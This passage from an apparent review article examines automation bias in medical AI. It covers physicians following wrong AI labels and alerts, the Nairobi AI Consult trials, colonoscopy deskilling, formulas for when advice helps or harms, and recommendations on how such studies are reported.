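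By this standard, an intensive care physician should be able to stop an extreme vasopressor dose without much added legal risk. The risk is less clear for plausible doses, because the sepsis guidelines leave so much to the physician that there may be no standard dose to follow instead. A senior colleague's agreement might then help in court as well as at the bedside. Jurors gave the radiologist credit for a second reading, but none of these studies tested whether they would do the same for a doctor who called for help.

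## What clinicians learn from repeated use of an AI tool

Most experiments so far have given clinicians no more than a few hours with an unfamiliar tool. A clinician who uses the same tool for months might learn where it goes wrong and stop trusting it in those cases. But they would have to find out what happened to their patients and connect those outcomes with the tool's advice.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn this way when they see the outcome immediately. The 223 participants signed up through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research volunteers, and said they were physicians. One experiment had 105 of them and the other had 118.

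The physicians imagined treating an invented rare disease with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. Knowing only the label, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

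| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 outcomes, physicians in both experiments still believed the drug worked about 20 points better for the patients the AI had picked out. When the drug was effective, this belief harmed the "low sensitivity" patients. The average physician left about 13 of these 30 patients untreated, and about seven fewer recovered than if all had been treated. Among the "high sensitivity" patients, about two fewer recovered.

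### Recovery with the drug and without it

To judge the drug, the physicians needed to compare two recovery rates:

effect = share who recover with treatment − share who recover without it

*When Success Is Not Enough* calls this difference Δp. Suppose a physician gives a drug to 20 patients, of whom 14 recover, and leaves 10 untreated, of whom 2 recover. The recovery rates are 70% and 20%, so the effect is 50 percentage points. If 7 of the 10 untreated patients recover instead, the effect is zero, even though the physician has seen 14 people get better after taking the drug.

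A physician who gives the drug to everyone the AI selects never sees how often those patients recover without it. With all 30 "high sensitivity" patients on the drug, about 21 would recover in either experiment, so the effective drug would look the same as the useless one. The average ratings for these patients were almost the same in both experiments, and close to 70. Many physicians may have reported only how often treated patients recovered.

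In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to estimate their recovery rate. A doctor in a clinic who believed the AI would have even less reason to withhold a promising drug, so the evidence against the AI might never accumulate and the belief could persist. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, found that the more often people used a useless medicine, the more likely they were to believe it worked.

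But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated across the two labels, and about 18 of them recovered anyway. That should have been enough to raise doubts about the drug.

The physicians could also have checked the labels by comparing treated patients. In the first experiment, about 19 of 27 treated "high sensitivity" patients and about 12 of 17 treated "low sensitivity" patients recovered, or roughly 70% of each group. One physician might see a gap by chance, but gaps in either direction would be equally likely and would cancel out over a hundred physicians. Perhaps the physicians remembered the number of recoveries, 19 against 12, instead of the rates. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, which reports earlier experiments with members of the public, notes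 that people often come to believe in a useless treatment when both treatment and recovery are common.

The members of the public made the same mistakes, although the researchers had not told them the labels came from an AI. The physicians' mistakes may therefore have had little to do with AI in particular. The study could not test this, because no group of physicians saw the same patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable were also no more likely to follow its labels.

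Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This justifies their treatment choices better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing the outcomes. They also had no earlier evidence that the AI was reliable, unlike users of the simulated mammography system, whose first ten suggestions were correct.

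### Colour-coded alerts in Nairobi

Outside laboratory studies, doctors learn about outcomes late, if at all. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, calls patients eight days after a visit, but in early 2025 fewer than 40% responded. Its clinicians get faster feedback from AI Consult, a tool that checks their work during the visit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's heart, which she says she would have missed on any other day. She credits the tool, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

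Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the record to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours:

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
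| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. Penda set the boundaries between colours by giving the model examples, such as missing vital signs, which always required a red alert. Early versions also showed red for many gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that rule because clinicians who see too many pop-ups start to ignore them all.

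From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics, who saw about half of the nearly 40,000 patients in the study. The tool ran silently for the other clinicians, so the researchers could count the alerts it would have shown them. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last response on some part of the record was still red.

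At first, the share left in red was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians who saw the alerts resolved hardly any more problems than those who didn't, partly because many alerts arrived too late. Penda made the tool faster, and from March it also coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. A month of using the tool had made little difference by itself, but nobody tested the coaching separately from the faster software.

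Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first response on any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts; their notes grew longer over the same period.

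The ranking counted every unresolved red alert against the clinician, so rightly overruling a wrong alert counted the same as ignoring a correct one. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They had practically no lasting disagreements with the tool, so if some of its alerts were wrong, they were probably following those too.

### Fewer errors, but what about the wrong alerts?

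Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant.

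The raters saw only the records, so fuller notes may have made some of the care look better than it was. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Even a real drop in errors does not show how clinicians respond when the tool is wrong, because it combines two effects:

fall in errors = errors that correct alerts prevent − errors that wrong alerts cause

Suppose that over 1,000 visits, correct alerts prevent 80 errors and wrong alerts cause 10, for a net reduction of 70. The net reduction would also be 70 if correct alerts prevented 70 errors and clinicians resisted every wrong alert, but clinicians show automation bias only in the first case.

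The total also does not show the errors that the tool missed. Raters found an error in 20.5% of diagnoses and 33.6% of treatments for which the tool's last response was green. A clinician who takes a green response as proof that nothing is wrong could make an omission error in any of these cases. The raters often disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. But one safety report from the group with the tool concerned a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy, for which the tool had suggested no safer alternative. Nobody can know whether that clinician would have checked more carefully without the tool.

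A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients benefited. It followed 9,347 patients of 103 Penda clinicians from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A modest benefit is possible, but the trial did not establish one. Experts again rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

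The trial also provides what the earlier study lacked, a count of how clinicians responded to wrong alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and a diagram in the paper traces what clinicians did with each kind:

| Experts' view of the alert | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
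| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians rejected wrong alerts almost twice as often as good ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But they fully followed wrong alerts just as often as good ones. These rates are rough because there were only 42 wrong alerts. Clinicians who partly followed a wrong alert may also have ignored the dangerous part.

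Under-reliance was far more common. The experts considered 214 of the 232 outright rejections unjustified, along with 487 of the 573 cases in which clinicians followed only part of the advice. Penda added no incentives to use the tool in this trial. Coaching and rankings might have led clinicians to accept more of the good alerts, but perhaps also more of the wrong ones. The review couldn't cover problems for which the tool gave no red alert.

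### Colonoscopy without AI after AI has arrived

Repeated use might also change how well clinicians work when the tool is off. Doctors who perform colonoscopies search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the three months before its arrival with three months after:

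| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to search without it.

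However, the rate with AI was also lower than before, although AI should have raised it. Either the doctors' searching had worsened by more than the AI could offset, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The patients did change, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of the patients.

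Chance may have contributed too. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. A centre that has had three unusually good months is likely to do worse in the next three, with or without AI. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

A before-and-after study needs a comparison with places where nothing was introduced:

effect of AI = change where AI arrived − change where it did not

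The study included no Polish centres without AI. If detection had also fallen by four points at such centres, only two points of the six-point fall could be due to AI. In a published reply to critics, three of the study's authors described it as a way to generate hypotheses. Sánchez found no other direct evidence that medical AI erodes skills.

In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no lasting loss of skill. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. After they lost it, their rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly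 different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish researchers also counted adenomas of every size. If doctors had become worse only at finding the smallest growths, the Norwegian study would have missed it.

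Loss of skill differs from automation bias, since a doctor working without AI has no advice to accept. But it could weaken the protection that experience seems to give against automation bias. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the loss "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less once a tool reliably does it and turn their attention elsewhere. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how well clinicians do with and without it.

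The Nairobi clinicians seemed to improve as they used AI Consult, perhaps because it comments only after they have entered a decision, so they keep practising. The colonoscopy system, by contrast, marks growths while the doctor is still searching. But the researchers measured the Nairobi clinicians' progress only while the tool was available. Penda could find out how much they had learned by hiding the tool's alerts from them for a few weeks and checking whether their first entries still triggered fewer red alerts.

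## How study design changes the measured reliance

The intensive care physicians studied by Festor and colleagues would have let 17% of the AI's unsafe doses go ahead. The pathologists in Guangzhou ended up with the AI's wrong diagnosis 77.5% of the time. The studies used different tasks and tools, but the researchers also made different choices about how often the AI was wrong, what to compare and what to count.

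| Study | Task and participants | Wrong advice | First answer recorded | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Prescribing, 120 students | 3 of 6 vignettes with support | No | No support; correct support | Missed 77.8% of unsafe medicines, against 49.1% without support |
| Gaube and colleagues | Chest X-rays, 265 physicians | 2 of 8 | No | Correct advice; same advice labelled as human | Label made no significant difference to accuracy |
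| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms, 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | No | Correct AI | 20–46% correct, against about 80% |
| Taib and colleagues | Mammograms, 10 readers | 28 of 60, natural | Yes, six weeks earlier | No AI | Caught 39% of cancers the AI missed, against 71% alone |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Tumour cell estimates, 28 experts | Large errors on about half of 20 images, natural | Yes, two weeks earlier | No AI | 38 harmful reversals in 560 assessments |
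| Guo and colleagues | Lung pathology, 8 pathologists | 2.3%, natural | In a separate session | No AI | 12 harmful reversals in 5,264 readings |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosis, 44 physicians | 3 of 6 | No | Correct AI | 76.1% of top diagnoses correct, against 90.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions, 46 physicians | 12.5%, natural | Yes | Own first answer | Resisted 64.6% of wrong advice |
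| Biro and colleagues | Patient messages, 20 physicians | 4 of 18 | No | None | Missed two-thirds of faulty drafts |
| Festor and colleagues | Sepsis doses, 38 physicians | 2 of 6 | Yes | Safe AI advice | Stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Red alerts in Nairobi clinics | 42 of 1,000, natural | Yes, in the record | Good alerts | Fully followed 21% of wrong alerts and 20% of good ones |

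### One count, several percentages

The lung pathology trial had 12 harmful reversals. Its tables also list 22 readings in which the pathologist was right both times although the AI was wrong. That makes 34 readings in which wrong advice could have caused a harmful reversal.

| Divide the 12 reversals by | Readings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All readings with AI | 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Readings in which the AI was wrong | 120 | 10% |
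| Readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right alone | 34 | 35% |

All three percentages are correct. A hospital that wants to know how often the AI will lead clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis needs the first, but that rate will change if the AI's accuracy changes. The second depends partly on how good the clinicians are without AI. Weak clinicians can look resistant to automation bias because they have few correct answers to lose. The third is the best guide to how clinicians respond to wrong advice, because it counts only readings in which they had a correct answer to give up.

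Measured reliance also depends on what researchers count as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. By that rule, the lung trial's rate would be 77.5%, because it would include pathologists who had also been wrong without the AI.

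The tumour cell experiment's 7% rate is 38 reversals divided by all 560 assisted assessments. Rosbach and colleagues note that this agrees with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier research across several specialties. But a rate calculated over all decisions depends on how often the AI was wrong, so similar rates are weak evidence that clinicians behaved similarly. For example, if the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the 25% line in 140 of the 560 assessments, and the experts had been right without the AI in 100 of those, the same 38 reversals would be 27% of the 140 and 38% of the 100.

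### When advice does more good than harm

The two reliance rates make it possible to estimate how the same clinicians would do with a better or worse AI:

change in accuracy = (1 − c) × p × A − c × (1 − p) × (1 − R)

Here, c is the accuracy of the clinicians' first answers, p is how often the AI is right, A is adoption of correct advice, and R is resistance to wrong advice. The first part of the formula counts the mistakes the AI's advice corrects, and the second counts the correct answers it turns into mistakes.

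In the dermatology experiment with CORA, the system that cites its sources, 70.8% of the physicians' initial answers were right (c). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time (A). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (R). With an AI that is right 90% of the time, these physicians would start out wrong while the AI was right in 26.3% of cases, and correcting 64.3% of those would raise their accuracy by 16.9 percentage points. They would start out right while the AI was wrong in 7.1% of cases, and giving up 35.4% of those answers would lower their accuracy by 2.5 points.

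| AI is right | Points gained | Points lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.4 | 12.5 | −3.1 |
| 57% | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 70% | 13.1 | 7.5 | +5.6 |
| 90% | 16.9 | 2.5 | +14.4 |

These figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the physicians' and that physicians follow advice at the same rates however often the AI is wrong. It also assumes that physicians keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, that they never reach the right answer when both their first answer and the advice are wrong, and that all their errors matter equally.

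If those assumptions hold, physicians who treat advice in the same way will perform worse with AI than without it when researchers plant errors in half of the cases, but much better with it when researchers plant errors in a tenth. Clinicians' accuracy in a planted-error study is therefore a poor predictor of their accuracy in a hospital, where the AI should be wrong much less often.

The 57% break-even point is also uncertain, because the resistance estimate comes from only 48 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 51.0% to 78.4%. The break-even point would be 65% at the low end of that interval and 45% at the high end. The break-even point depends on the clinicians' skill too. Clinicians who are right 90% of the time without AI, and who follow advice at the same rates, would need an AI that is right 83% of the time to avoid losing accuracy.

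### When clinicians and AI make the same mistakes

The assumption that CORA and physicians err independently is wrong. CORA was right on 473 of the 521 questions that physicians first answered correctly (91%), but on only 171 of the 215 that they first got wrong (80%). Questions that were difficult for physicians tended to be difficult for CORA too. Both were wrong on 44 questions, compared with about 27 if their errors had been independent.

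Each additional shared error removes one case in which the AI could have corrected the physician and one in which it could have misled them. These physicians accepted correct advice more readily than wrong advice, so shared errors reduced their gain from the AI, though only slightly in this experiment. With CORA's actual accuracy of 87.5%, the formula gives a gain of 13.3 points, and using the real overlap reduces it to 12.6. The measured gain was 11.8 because physicians abandoned six correct answers that CORA agreed with.

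In lung pathology, the AI's errors overlapped much more with the pathologists' own. The AI was right every time on the third of cases that pathologists found easiest, and 94.1% of the time on the hardest third. If its errors had been independent of theirs, about 100 of its 120 wrong answers would have been shown to a pathologist who was right without the AI, but the actual number was 34.

Clinicians' first answers are usually correct more often when researchers plant the AI's errors than when a real model makes them. Measuring reliance only among cases where the first answer was correct removes much of the difference between planted and natural errors, but not all of it. When a real model fails on a hard case, a clinician who first got it right may have been unsure, and so easier to sway.

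*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that before adopting an LLM, hospitals use their own cases to measure how often clinicians and the LLM are both wrong. In its example of 1,000 cases, only the clinicians are wrong in 8.0%, only the LLM in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The total error rates are therefore 9.5% for clinicians and 7.5% for the LLM. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are about twice as common as expected. By the same comparison, shared errors were 1.6 times as common as expected with CORA and 4.3 times in the lung trial.

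Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they help clinicians. One might fail on the same cases that clinicians get wrong, while the other gets those cases right. The second model can help only if clinicians recognise when to believe it, and its mistakes will more often fall on cases that clinicians had judged correctly.

### Rare errors may be harder to catch

The break-even calculation also assumes that clinicians resist wrong advice equally well whether it is common or rare. The monitoring research that Lyell and colleagues cite suggests that wrong advice is harder to resist when it is rare, and a clinician who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions has less reason to check the next one.

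Suppose an AI improves from 90% to 95% accuracy. At the 64.6% resistance rate in the CORA experiment, harmful reversals would fall from 25 to about 13 per 1,000 cases. But if physicians came to trust the AI so much that resistance fell to 20%, reversals would rise to 28 per 1,000.

This effect has a limit, because physicians can at most follow all of the wrong advice. At 99% accuracy, that would cause only about seven harmful reversals per 1,000 cases. A large enough improvement in the AI must therefore reduce the total number of these reversals, unless long use of the AI also makes clinicians worse at forming their own first answers. The remaining errors could still be much harder to catch, so a hospital can't assume that clinicians will notice them because they noticed more frequent ones.

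The experiments don't clearly show that reliance changes with the share of advice that is wrong. In the CORA experiment, where 12.5% of advice was wrong, physicians gave up 35.4% of the correct answers that the advice contradicted. In the lung trial, where 2.3% was wrong, the rate was 35.3%. These similar rates don't show that reliance is constant, because the tasks, tools and clinicians differed and the lung trial's figure comes from comparing separate sessions.

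A better test would give clinicians the same wrong suggestions mixed with different numbers of correct ones. In a related study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) took mammograms that radiologists had originally assessed in ordinary screening and had readers assess them in a set where half the women had cancer, first without AI and later with it. This design addresses the effect of cancer prevalence, not of how often the AI is wrong.

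Studying how clinicians respond to rare AI errors requires many decisions. When half the AI's advice is wrong, researchers need about 280 decisions to collect 100 in which the AI is wrong and the clinician was right at first, assuming clinicians are as accurate as the dermatology physicians. When 2% is wrong, they need about 7,000. Researchers therefore have a good practical reason to plant many errors, but doing so leaves them with the least evidence about the error rates that matter most in hospitals.

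### What each comparison can establish

Comparing clinicians who receive wrong AI advice with unaided clinicians measures the harm the advice causes. Comparing them with clinicians who receive correct advice also counts the help they missed. Comparing them with clinicians who receive the same wrong advice labelled as a person's tests whether they trust machines in particular.

An unaided group may be too easy to beat, however, because clinicians at work can look things up. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 250 physicians write treatment plans for nine cases each. They wrote three without help, three with reference material retrieved from a medical knowledge base, and three with an AI system that used the same knowledge base. The researchers scored how fully each plan met requirements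 that specialists had set for the case:

| Help available | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Retrieved reference material | 61.1 |
| AI system | 66.3 |

The AI's benefit was 12.9 points compared with no help, but only 5.2 compared with the reference material. Wang and colleagues did not plant errors, but the choice of comparison affects measured harm in the same way. A doctor could also misread a guideline or apply one that doesn't fit the patient, and researchers could measure how often that happens by including a group with ordinary reference sources.

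Comparing clinicians with their own first answers needs fewer participants, but a second look or ordinary inconsistency can change an answer without any advice. In the lung trial, pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis with the AI in 20 readings where their first diagnosis and the AI's were both right. The AI's advice can't explain those changes, so some of the 12 harmful reversals may also come from ordinary inconsistency. A group that answered twice without advice would show how many such changes to expect.

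### What participants see and hear beforehand

Dratsch and colleagues and Festor and colleagues both began their experiments with correct suggestions, which probably increased reliance. Neither experiment included a group that started without them, so the size of the increase is unknown.

Instructions also affect measured reliance. Lyell and colleagues warned students that alerts could be wrong and told them to believe the drug reference if the two disagreed, but also showed them a video of the alerts working correctly. The students still followed most of the false alarms, so a single warning at the start was not enough, although it may have helped some.

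Chanda and colleagues never told physicians whether CORA's advice had been right, whereas one group of participants in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* saw the chatbot's accuracy on medical tests. Participants who know nothing about a tool's record may trust it more than clinicians who use it every day do. The most realistic study instructions would be those a hospital would give its staff.

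### Many decisions from few clinicians

An experiment can produce hundreds of decisions from a handful of people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels that may burst), once with AI and once without, for a total of 360 readings. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

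This looks like strong protection from experience, but if the three experience groups were equal in size, each group's 30 readings came from just three people. One unusually trusting reader could change the result a lot. A standard formula estimates how many independent decisions such data are worth:

effective number = decisions / (1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how much more alike one person's decisions are than those of different people. Thirty readings by three people would give only about as much information as 11 independent readings if the correlation were 0.2. The readers also saw the same scans, so a few especially misleading images could have a large effect on the results.

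Researchers can account for the similarity among decisions made by the same person. Lyell and colleagues tested only comparisons in which each student contributed one vignette per condition. They had calculated that 120 students would be enough to detect a difference of 25 points. Chanda and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling physicians instead of individual decisions.

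Even large studies can contain very few informative decisions. The lung trial's rate of 35% is based on 34 readings of at most 15 cases. Pathologists gave up four of six correct answers when deciding between two types of lung cancer and none of three when judging samples taken during surgery. These numbers are far too small to show that one task is riskier than the other.

The same problem affects the checks that Amoei and colleagues recommend. As an example, they suggest rejecting an LLM if it and the clinicians are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, an LLM whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

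Sánchez points out that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm. A trial that finds higher average accuracy and no significant increase in harmful reversals may have included too few wrong recommendations to detect such an increase.

### What researchers should report

Several guidelines set out what researchers should report about medical AI. Under DECIDE-AI, published in 2022 for early studies of AI decision support in clinical use, researchers should report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations, whether its advice changed their minds, what errors occurred, and how easy it was to use. SPIRIT-AI covers clinical trial plans, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomised trials, including how researchers identified and analysed the AI's mistakes. Chanda and colleagues followed SPIRIT-AI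 and CONSORT-AI in parts of their study.

These guidelines make it easier to judge an experiment, but they don't settle which denominator to use. According to Amoei and colleagues, current standards also don't require researchers to report how often clinicians and AI are wrong on the same cases. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. They recommend reporting results separately for cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, especially when the AI is wrong.

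The simplest remedy is for researchers to publish the number of decisions for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer, with each marked right or wrong, along with the number of clinicians and cases behind each count. Readers could then calculate all three rates of harmful reversal, check whether the errors were independent, and estimate what the same clinicians would gain or lose with a different AI.
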